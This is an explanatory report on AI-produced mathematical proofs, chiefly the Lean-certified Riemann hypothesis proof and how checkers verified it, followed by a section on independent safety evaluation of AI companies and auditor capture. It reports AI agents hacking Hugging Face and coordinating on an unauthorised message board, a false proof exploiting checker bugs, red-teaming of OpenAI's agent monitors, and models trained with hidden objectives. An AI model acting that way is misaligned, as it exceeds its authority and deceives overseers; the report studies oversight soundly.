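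Journals also receive papers that AI has written for established mathematicians. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) report that one of them gave a journal a quick opinion in September 2026 on a paper by a prominent author. While reading it, he began to suspect that AI had written all of it. A note at the end disclosed that the author had used AI, but didn't make clear how much, or whether the author had gone through the proof line by line. Readers could once assume that anyone who had written a long technical paper had at least worked through the argument, but an editor who wants to know this now has to ask.

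### What mathematicians have asked of the companies

Mathematicians had tried to set ground rules before the October release. In June 2026 an international group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which grew out of a workshop at Leiden University the previous September. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the signatories include Peter Scholze, Kevin Buzzard, Terence Tao and Scott Aaronson. In the declaration, the group warns about convincing proofs with almost invisible errors, and about models that use people's work without citing it. They also warn that mathematicians could come to depend on closed systems and expensive computing, that companies have an incentive to announce results in press releases and blog posts instead of refereed journals, and that researchers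 could lose control over their own research.

OpenAI met some of these concerns in October. It consulted an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and says it drew on the group's recommendations. It set out procedures for revising and citing the papers, and the withdrawals appeared in a public record of changes. But it announced the results on its own website and put the papers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model that produced them was not public. It says it is looking for a site run by the mathematical community to host the papers and is working towards releasing the model.

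Wilton objected strongly to OpenAI's decision not to use journals, arguing that it made the results impossible for mathematicians to digest. This is a fair complaint about a single important theorem. But if the company had submitted all 722 papers, unpaid referees would have had to do the work of checking them, leaving less time for everyone else's papers. It might be better to submit the most important papers and publish the rest only with a complete Lean proof or the name of a person who has read them.

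### Whose results get read

Specialists who are short of time read the papers that seem most worthwhile, and they are clearly drawn to famous problems. Experts were reading the quasi-Riemann hypothesis paper within two weeks, although its short formal statement and Lean proof made it one of the papers where expert checking was least necessary. They were presumably reading to understand the ideas, which is a good reason, but this did little to reduce the risk of undetected errors elsewhere in the release.

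An author's name also affects whether a paper gets read. The prominent author's paper reached a specialist although it appeared to be AI-written, while the journal turned Fukui's away because of the kind of paper it was. In hindsight the journal was right about Fukui's paper, and editors who ignored the history of such claims would waste much of their referees' time. But under the same policy, they would also turn away a correct proof from an unknown author. Fukui notes that Lean's kernel checks every file the same way, whoever wrote it, but that people still decide whose files to check.

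A large company has the same advantage as a famous author, on a bigger scale. More than a hundred mathematicians sent Proofs and Prompts their reactions within days of the release. Someone unknown who posted the same 722 papers would probably not have drawn a similar response. Outsiders should therefore be careful about treating attention as evidence of quality. Heavy scrutiny makes mistakes more likely to be found, but the amount of discussion about a release is a poor guide to how many of its papers anyone has read.

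Mathematicians who wanted to prevent as many errors as possible would probably start with papers that have no Lean proof and that other papers depend on. In October, the two papers behind the result on Hilbert's tenth problem were obvious candidates. If either was wrong, the third paper, which uses them to prove the result, would lose its proof. Two of the papers that OpenAI withdrew over a single wrong sign lost their proofs this way.

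## The Riemann hypothesis: certified before anyone could explain it

On 20 November 2026, six weeks after OpenAI's October release, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, though at the time nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

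The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which adds up 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ and so on when s is greater than 1. Mathematicians have a standard way of extending it to every other complex number except 1. The extended function equals zero at the negative even numbers (−2, −4, −6 and so on), which are called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every other zero has a real part of ½.

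The zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million for a proof (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

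### A proof without a paper

Alpöge's archive contains 175,187 files, with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. He had tried to get Claude to write the proof in prose, but the text ran past 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, one mathematician would need more than twelve working years to read it. Alpöge decided not to post it. In a passage that Quanta Magazine quotes, he admitted that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics".

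His note describes the argument only in fragments. The argument derives from a method Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems, where the task is to show that a curve does not have too many points. The method constructs a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of those points, as x³ is zero three times over at x = 0. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero five times over at each point, the curve has at most 20 points.

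Repeated zeros have no obvious meaning for ordinary whole numbers. Maier explains that the new proof imitates them with a long chain of theta lifts, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. The chain's length grows with the square root of the length of the sum over the primes. Alpöge credits Claude with this idea.

Quanta Magazine contrasts this work with OpenAI's October results, almost all of which came from a simple prompt. Alpöge's note describes work from 6 October to 16 November, in which he steered Claude towards the right approach until he could no longer keep up. He and two colleagues also released AI-assisted results about fluids on the same day as the Riemann proof. Tao (2026) listed the day's results from most to least "digested" in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the Riemann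 proof last.

### What the checkers did

Members of the Lean and Mathlib communities began checking the files within hours. One was Andrew Sutherland of MIT, editor-in-chief of a number theory journal. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records each check and the time it finished.

| Check | What it guards against | Result on 20 November (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
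| Compile all 175,187 files | Missing or broken parts | No errors, 16:43 |
| List the axioms | Assuming the theorem instead of proving it | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | An altered library | 8,322 files identical |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Steps that do not follow | All accepted, about 18:17 |
| Run nanoda | A bug in Lean's kernel | Accepted, 19:05 |
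| Run con-leche | A bug in Lean's kernel or a flaw in its logic | Accepted, 21:19 |
| Match the theorems to separately prepared statements | A theorem that only looks like the Riemann hypothesis | All five match, 21:19 |
| Run lean4lean | A bug in Lean's kernel | All accepted, about 21:55 |

The three standard axioms are part of ordinary mathematics in Lean, and nearly everything in Mathlib depends on them. One of them lets a mathematician pick an element from any nonempty collection.

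To match the theorems, the community wrote a short file that states them, imports only Mathlib and leaves the proofs blank. A program then checked that Alpöge's code proves exactly those statements using the same definitions. Without this step, a file could contain a theorem called "riemannHypothesis" that uses its own, much easier definition of the zeta function.

Some of the checks ran into problems. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not handle one kind of definition in the proof, so they neither accepted nor rejected it. A newer version of con-leche could handle the definition and accepted the proof. If someone had loosened the checker's rules to let the proof through, and the change allowed false theorems, it should have broken con-leche's own consistency proof.

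Lean code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious file could in theory tamper with the checks. The checkers therefore worked on an export, a file that lists the steps of the proof as plain data. Volunteers also recompiled the code in a sandbox with no network access and got the same export.

Torres notes that Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University separately compiled the code soon after Sutherland. Michael Rubinstein also worked separately, using servers at the University of Waterloo to compile the code, list its axioms, and run Lean's kernel and nanoda on it. Rubinstein (2026) reported on 21 November, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, that all four checks had finished without errors.

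By then, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof and said it passed all four tests that Kevin Buzzard had set out on Xena nine days earlier.

Their statement may have been slightly early. It includes Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the export, but Maier reports that the official kernel and Comparator were both still working through it on the morning of 22 November. Buzzard had said he was waiting for Comparator to finish. The statement and Maier's report may refer to different runs, and the official kernel had already accepted the compiled files one by one. Fukui cites Sutherland's page, later in November, as showing that six kernels had accepted the proof.

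An outsider can repeat most of this without anyone's permission. Sutherland posted the export as a 7.7-gigabyte download that unpacks to about 62 gigabytes. The quickest check uses con-leche, which took under four minutes on a 64-thread machine. It needs about 50 gigabytes of memory, which is more than an ordinary laptop has but is available on a rented server. Anyone who doubts that the posted export is Alpöge's proof can compile his files and compare the result, though this takes longer.

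### A statement written years earlier

All of these checks depend on the formal statement, which for the Riemann hypothesis is one sentence long. It was already in Mathlib:

For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½.

The first condition picks out the zeros, and the second leaves out the trivial ones. A small mistake here could have ruined the statement. If n could be any complex number, for example, every s would equal −2(n + 1) for some n. The statement would then exclude every zero, so a student could prove it in a few lines.

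The condition that s is not 1 excludes the point where the zeta function has no value, because the function grows without limit nearby. But every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built Lean's version of the zeta function, which they describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Their construction involves dividing by 1 − s, and Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the function has a value at 1 that nobody chose. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives this value as about −0.977.

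The formal statement of the hypothesis that Loeffler first announced did not exclude 1. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that if the accidental value at 1 were 0, then 1 would count as a zero with the wrong real part, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would be false for a reason that had nothing to do with primes. Loeffler and Stoll proved that the value is not 0, so the early version was equivalent to the correct one, but the current version excludes 1 anyway.

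Specialists caught this danger long before anyone had a proof to defend. Fukui calls the people who wrote and examined the statement the "effective referees" of Alpöge's theorem. They could not have shaped the statement to suit his proof, and neither he nor Claude could choose an easier one. Fukui adds that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the proof's author wrote it. That fairly describes the statements in OpenAI's August results, which include 218 new definitions.

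Someone who distrusts Lean's definition of the zeta function can also read an equivalent statement about divisors and logarithms instead. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to Robin's inequality, which says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than 1.781 × n × log log n (1.781 is rounded). For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,878. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation to prove this inequality, and that Comparator approved the result.

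Alpöge's other four theorems have had less protection against misstatement. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and three state the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... Mathlib defines the functions, but the statements about them, which are only a few lines long, came with the release. Artificial Wasteland removed the statements' conditions one at a time and used Lean to prove what each one excluded. Rubinstein also explains why the statements correctly express the hypotheses. However, the communities' certificate mentions only the Riemann hypothesis itself.

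### Claude on both sides

Claude helped find the proof and wrote the Lean code with Alpöge. It had also written con-leche under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Lean FRO, which endorsed the certificate, takes money from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. If the case for the proof consisted of referees' opinions, these ties to Anthropic would give an outsider good reason to discount most of those opinions.

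When someone runs a check with Claude Code, Claude types the commands and reads the results. It could misread a result or even report a success that never happened. But nanoda gives the same answer whoever starts it. Sutherland published his commands, his logs and digital fingerprints of the files, so a false report would be easy to expose. Elliot Arledge rebuilt the proof separately and also ran nanoda. Some of the dozens of people who compiled the code probably used Claude too, and it would be useful to know how many did not. Anyone worried about this can type the commands by hand.

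The verdict does not depend on con-leche either. People wrote Lean's kernel, nanoda and lean4lean, and all three accepted the proof.

The AI system could have exploited bugs in the proof checkers, as the false Collatz proof of July 2026 did when it got past both Lean's kernel and an out-of-date nanoda. A system capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis might also be capable of finding several bugs at once, and nobody has read the 17 million lines in which it could have hidden the trick. However, Alpöge's files use a version of Lean from after that summer's repairs, and the trick would have to work on several separately written programs. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was approximately zero, an informal judgement that seems reasonable.

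So Claude's involvement gives little reason to doubt that the theorem is true. It would matter much more if people had relied on Claude to judge whether the formal statement accurately expressed the Riemann hypothesis, since no program could have caught a mistake in that judgment. They did not have to, because specialists had settled that question years before.

### The day after the stock market debut

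Alpöge released the proof one day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In his note, he called the timing "horrible" and said that the cynical explanation for it was false. By his account, he had the result by 16 November, asked the company's leaders when he could announce it, and learned of a constraint, which he did not specify. It may have been related to the share sale, since companies selling shares to the public usually have to be careful about what they announce. He wrote that he alone was responsible for the decision to stop waiting.

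An outsider cannot check this account. Anthropic clearly stood to gain from the news, though it would have gained more obviously by announcing it before the sale, and Quanta Magazine noted on 20 November that the company had made no official announcement. Outsiders had to consider people's interests when judging Mochizuki's disputed proof of the abc conjecture because they could not test the argument. They could test the Riemann proof, and the possible motives for releasing it on a particular Friday do not affect whether a checker accepts it. Those motives are, however, a reason to read the company's descriptions of what Claude did by itself more carefully.

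### A shorter proof and the first guides

Alpöge expected other people to simplify the proof massively, and the first shortening took five days. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines of code, less than 0.5% of the original length. A second edition, meant to be easier to read, has about 300,000 lines. Fukui quotes the warning that came with the code: "No mathematician has read it through."

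Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day. Comparator confirmed that it proves the same five statements, and six kernels accepted it after a five-hour run. His university's computers did not allow the usual sandbox, but Sutherland ran the same check inside one and got the same result. The two proofs use different versions of Mathlib. The wording of Mathlib's statement is identical in both, but Artificial Wasteland quotes Sutherland's caveat that nobody had formally checked that all the underlying definitions are equivalent.

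The short version reworks the original and comes from the same company and model, so it is not independent evidence as a proof by another group would be. But it is far easier to rerun, and a person looking for something suspicious has much less to search.

Explaining the proof is taking longer than certifying it. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later, written with Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The guide covers only the zeta function. It shows that the Riemann hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper limit on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that the guide proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but proves none of them outright. A number theorist who reads the guide will understand much better how the argument is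 organised, but will still have to rely on Lean for the hardest parts.

A guide can also contain mistakes, because no kernel has checked it. When OpenAI published both a paper and a Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, the two did not match. Torres points out that Alpöge avoided that problem by releasing only Lean. Anyone who now writes the proof out for human readers could reintroduce it. Bartosz Naskręcki has published a piece-by-piece reading of the compact edition. AI agents produced the reading, and he labels it as not yet refereed by a human.

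On 24 November the mathematicians Anurag Sahay, Will Sawin and Lior Silberman proposed a Polymath project, an online collaboration open to anyone. One of its stated goals is a human-readable proof. Sawin had helped rework OpenAI's unit distance proof in May, but that proof was far shorter.

### The million-dollar prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute adopted its current prize rules in 2018. As Fukui summarises them, a solution must appear in a qualifying outlet, two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians must generally accept it. Posting files on a personal website presumably does not qualify. If a paper came out in 2027, the institute could not award the prize before 2029.

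Fukui argues that these rules belong to a time when nobody could check correctness directly. For famous problems, he would prefer a public list of formal statements agreed in advance. Anyone could then submit a proof for a kernel to check. This would suit the Riemann hypothesis, though most problems are not in Mathlib. Agreeing on the statement would become the hard part, and a mistake like the one Buzzard and Ellenberg warned about could cost a million dollars.

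The two-year wait seems unnecessary if its only purpose is to give people time to find an error. But the institute also has to decide who deserves the money, and a kernel cannot help with that. Alpöge guided the work but says he does not fully understand the result, Claude proposed the decisive step, and the people who eventually explain the proof will not have discovered it.

### What is a proof for?

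Some critics think the certificate misses the point. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something people can understand and share. After OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement in September, they had considered in *After Math* (2026) whether AI was about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say computers solved chess.

Their main reason concerns trust. Mathematicians often take one another's word for things, but a proof lets them believe a theorem without doing so, because a reader can in principle check every step alone. De Toffoli and Duede think this is possible only if people can grasp the argument. They accept that ordinary proofs have gaps and small mistakes. Mathematicians usually explain that such proofs are still convincing because someone could turn them into complete formal ones, and this has made formal proof look like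 the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the large number of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to want a different ideal.

For most people, a machine-checked proof seems to require less trust in specialists than a readable one. Someone without training in number theory would have to take specialists' word for even a short, beautiful proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but they can rent a server and confirm that several checkers accept Alpöge's export. They still have to trust the people who wrote the checkers and the theorem statement, but not anyone's opinion of the proof. Specialists sometimes have to rely on one another even when proofs are readable, since nobody had personally checked every part of the classification of finite simple groups.

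De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about what number theorists have lost. In the past, anyone who proved an important theorem had to understand why it was true, so mathematicians could expect the proof to bring new ideas. Sanderson (2026) similarly argues in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* that proofs have served as a proxy for the real goal of improving human understanding. Sanderson wants universities to credit people for new and compelling explanations, as they have for new proofs.

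In 1994 the topologist William Thurston argued that a mathematician's job is to help people understand mathematics, and that formal checking is not the main reason mathematicians' results can be trusted. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted a clear line between speculative and rigorous results. The Riemann proof supports his first claim, because mathematicians began writing guides as soon as they had a theorem they could not explain. It counts against the second, at least for this theorem, because formal checking is the only reason anyone has to believe the result.

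Fukui replies to the critics by separating the two questions. Lean has settled whether the hypothesis is true. What remains is an "understanding debt": mathematicians still need to understand the proof, but for reasons other than establishing that the hypothesis is true. This seems right. The thousands of papers that assume the hypothesis no longer need to, whether or not their authors ever learn how the proof works. (Papers that assume a generalised version are covered only if it is the one for Dirichlet L-functions.) Refusing to use the theorem until someone could explain it would mean ignoring very strong evidence.

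Fukui says the debt matters because methods "only travel through minds", so nobody can apply the chain of theta lifts to another problem without knowing why it works. That may be too strong, since Claude could presumably reuse the method even if no person understood it, which would leave Anthropic's mathematicians with another theorem to explain. But mathematicians will need an explanation as well as a certificate if they want to choose the next problem themselves, or to judge whether the method could reach the wider families of L-functions that Alpöge's theorems leave out. Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, according to Torres.

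## Safety tests of advanced AI: who does them and who pays

An outsider who doubts an AI company's claim that its newest model is safe to release can't check it as they could check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by renting a server and running several proof checkers. Nobody has written the safety claim as a formal statement that a proof checker could accept or reject, and the company keeps much of the evidence secret. Everyone else depends on the company's own staff and on a few outside evaluators, who test AI models and examine how companies build and guard them.

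### What a safety test can show

Unlike a proof, a safety test covers only the cases that somebody tried. Suppose evaluators send a model 3,000 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. A standard statistical rule lets them be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of that kind. If people send it 100,000 such requests a day, it might comply with up to 100 of them. That estimate holds only if the test requests resemble the real ones, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that nobody tested.

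Testers can also misread their results. Anthropic's *Evaluating AI systems* describes a social bias test on which models scored as perfectly unbiased. When staff looked more closely, they found that the models were not answering the questions.

Companies also test a model many times while training it. The blogger nostalgebraist raised a problem with this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, after reading Anthropic's account of how it tested Claude 4. If a company uses the test results to guide training and stops when the model passes, the model it releases is bound to pass, whether or not it is safe. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing a set of tests by luck. If the company tests it once, it will pass 10% of the time. If the company tests up to 20 versions, adjusting the model after each failure, and releases the first that passes, it will release a dangerous model about 88%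 of the time. This is the worst case, in which none of the adjustments makes the model any safer. An outsider with new tests, which the company has not trained against, can therefore provide evidence that the company's own results cannot.

### Who the evaluators are in late 2026

AI companies' own staff do most of the testing. They know the models best and can see almost everything, but their employer pays them and decides what they may publish, and many of them own its shares.

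The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American nonprofit that studies whether companies are likely to lose control of their AI systems. Its website lists 27 technical staff. Most of its funding comes from donations by foundations, wealthy individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and a little comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does accept "significant free tokens" from the companies, which means free use of their models.

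In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its tests of unreleased models as informal pilots and said that it had no formal arrangements giving it a right to access. By 2026 it was examining companies from the inside, but still with each company's agreement.

Apollo Research, a smaller group in London, tests whether models deceive the people who use or supervise them. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes a different view of funding, arguing that evaluators should get fair pay, as they would in larger, established industries. Until someone sets up a common fund, that pay would mostly come from the companies whose models they test.

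The UK and US governments each have their own evaluator. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is far smaller, and in 2024 Congress allowed it up to $10 million. Taxpayers fund both, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but both began by testing models under voluntary agreements with the companies.

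The newest tester is the consulting firm Accenture. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, or about $200 million a year, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The year before, METR asked donors for about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026, according to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

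### Two people and three weeks

METR's review of OpenAI, published in October 2026, gives an idea of the scale of these checks. OpenAI has a system that monitors its own AI agents for signs of unintended behavior. From 21 July to 11 August, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, tried to find ways around it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access to the company's code, the instructions given to the monitoring models, and internal documents. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found previously unknown weaknesses, and OpenAI received a 61-page report that is not public.

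The two visitors had three weeks to evaluate OpenAI's monitoring, which amounts to six weeks of one person's work. By comparison, the twelve referees of the Kepler conjecture proof had four years, and the proof did not change while they read it. OpenAI was already changing its monitoring during the visit, and the visitors did not evaluate the changes. A public account of their work therefore describes a system that was out of date before the account was published.

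In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents spent several days hacking the AI company Hugging Face, coordinating on a message board that nobody had authorised. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned for two days but, as a commenter on the LessWrong version points out, it invited the team back twice to look at more data because the data it had first provided were not enough. OpenAI's willingness to help is to its credit, but the investigators could see more only because the company agreed.

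In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto publication of their conclusions but can require them to remove sensitive information.

The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, and it published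 a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

So readers know that the gap exists and roughly where it is. The referees of Mochizuki's papers never told anyone that much. But readers still cannot test the reasoning. The mathematicians OpenAI chose to read its unit distance proof were easier to believe because any other specialist could read the same proof and object.

Secrecy also limits how far evaluators can check one another. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR might therefore miss a mistake made by two people working on such a model, because their colleagues would have no chance to notice it.

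### How an evaluator can be captured

Capture happens when people who are meant to check an organisation come to serve its interests. The economist George Stigler made the idea famous in 1971, when he argued that industries tend to acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture doesn't require bribery. For example, an evaluator may give a company the benefit of the doubt a little more often each year without ever noticing the change.

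Payment is the most familiar route, and it need not be in cash. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the critic Gyges (2026) points out that free tokens are worth a lot of money because tokens are the main product AI companies sell. Gyges also reports that Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, gave money to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that this programme gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the foundation meant the money to reach METR but admits there is no proof.

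An evaluator that accepts no payment from AI companies still needs them to grant it access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected the project's design and some smaller decisions. METR contested relatively few of the redactions that companies requested, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also offered companies a "silent exit option", which presumably let them withdraw without an announcement.

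METR stands by its conclusions, and each of these decisions is easy to defend separately. The most worrying is letting companies leave quietly, because those with bad results can then drop out and readers see only the companies that stayed.

People also move between AI companies and the organizations that test their models. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist of the UK institute, had both worked at OpenAI. A tester who hopes to work for a company one day has a reason not to embarrass it, and one who used to work there may find it hard to think badly of former colleagues. But having worked at a company also makes testers better at the job, since they know where it is likely to have cut corners.

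Joint work can also leave evaluators judging something they helped to make. Apollo Research and OpenAI published research together in 2025 on training models not to deceive. METR helped develop the idea that companies should measure a model's abilities and add safeguards as it reaches certain thresholds, and many companies have adopted policies based on it. When METR now examines whether a model has crossed such a threshold, it can say with authority how the policy should work, but it is less likely to be the first to conclude that the whole approach was a mistake.

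A shared outlook is the hardest of these influences to see from outside. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. People who read the same papers and spend time together tend to worry about the same things. METR was set up to study loss of control, so its silence on surveillance or unfair treatment is not evidence that those risks are low. Evaluators from one social circle may share a blind spot and, as in the earlier calculation, adding more of them would not remove it.

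Working inside a company makes several of these influences stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes station inside banks. He meant this as a recommendation, but embedded bank supervision has a mixed record. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described staff who had become too deferential to the banks, and one person told him of seeing "the capture set in" within three weeks. Those supervisors worked for a central bank, and the banks could not dismiss them. METR's staff have less protection, because Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

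### An experiment with pollution auditors

All of this shows how capture could happen, but not how much difference it makes. The best evidence on one route to capture comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when a factory stops choosing and paying its own auditor (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

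Gujarat already required its more polluting plants to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired a private auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state regulator. The researchers took 473 plants and divided them at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they made four changes over two years:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
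- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in their smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, which would be very unlikely if the auditors had measured honestly. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. In response, plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ), with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

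Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time. They reported more truthfully at plants where someone else had hired them than at plants that had hired them directly. Because the same people behaved differently when their incentives changed, the difference between the groups cannot be explained by one having more honest auditors.

This is strong evidence that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor, and applies most directly to a company like Accenture, which Anthropic hires and pays. It is weaker evidence about METR, which takes no fees. The researchers also introduced the random assignment, the central fund and the repeated measurements at the same time, so nobody can tell from the main result how much each contributed.

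The repeated measurements would be the hardest part to copy. An engineer can put a probe in a chimney and find out within hours whether an auditor told the truth, but no comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is safe. The nearest equivalent is to give auditors a model with a planted fault and see whether they find it. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model at Anthropic to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model and couldn't see its inner workings or training data, failed. Regulators could give evaluators such tests regularly and publish the scores, though planted faults may be easier to find than real ones.

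Random assignment requires enough interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had plenty of firms that could measure smoke, but very few organisations can examine the training of an advanced AI model, and most of those already have ties to at least one of the AI companies.

Gujarat's regulator could also shut a plant down, so the owners had reason to care whether the auditors reported truthfully. An evaluator's honest report may change very little if nobody can act on it.

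### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

One public dispute about an AI evaluator's funding concerned a mathematics test. In November 2024 the nonprofit research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The best models could then solve about 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25%.

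On the same day, Epoch AI disclosed in an acknowledgement added to its paper that OpenAI had supported the project. Few people noticed until January 2025, when someone who had worked on the benchmark complained on the forum LessWrong that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's support. Some of them might have refused to take part if they had. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, replied that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

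OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them. It could see most of the answers as well as the questions. Epoch AI said the two had verbally agreed that OpenAI would not train its models on this material, but outsiders could not check whether OpenAI had kept this promise. Access to the answers could also help the company without breaching the agreement, for example by showing it which kinds of mathematics to work on.

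Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the public version of o3, which scored about 10%. The gap between that and OpenAI's own score has innocent explanations, since OpenAI had used a different version of the model and more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But people judging whether those explanations were enough now knew that OpenAI had paid for the test, owned the questions and had most of the answers.

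In response to the dispute, Epoch AI published an account of what OpenAI owned and could see. It also began withholding the solutions to 50 problems so that it could compare a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. When it later released a harder set of problems, it still took OpenAI's money but disclosed the funding at the start. This seems a reasonable outcome for a benchmark, because readers who know about the funding can look for a difference between the two sets of scores. Disclosing a conflict of interest helps much less when an evaluator's evidence is secret, because readers know to be suspicious but have nothing to examine.

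Anyone can recheck a proof written in Lean, a proof-checking program, no matter who funds the program. But the problems in FrontierMath, a math benchmark for AI, had to stay secret because a model could otherwise learn the answers.

### Rules for 2027

Until late 2026 no common rules required AI companies to have outside auditors. In September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, which included a promise to work with them. On 3 December the companies added dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

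| What each company agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| Publish a dated plan for technical controls | December 2026 |
| Bring basic standards for these controls into force | January 2027 |
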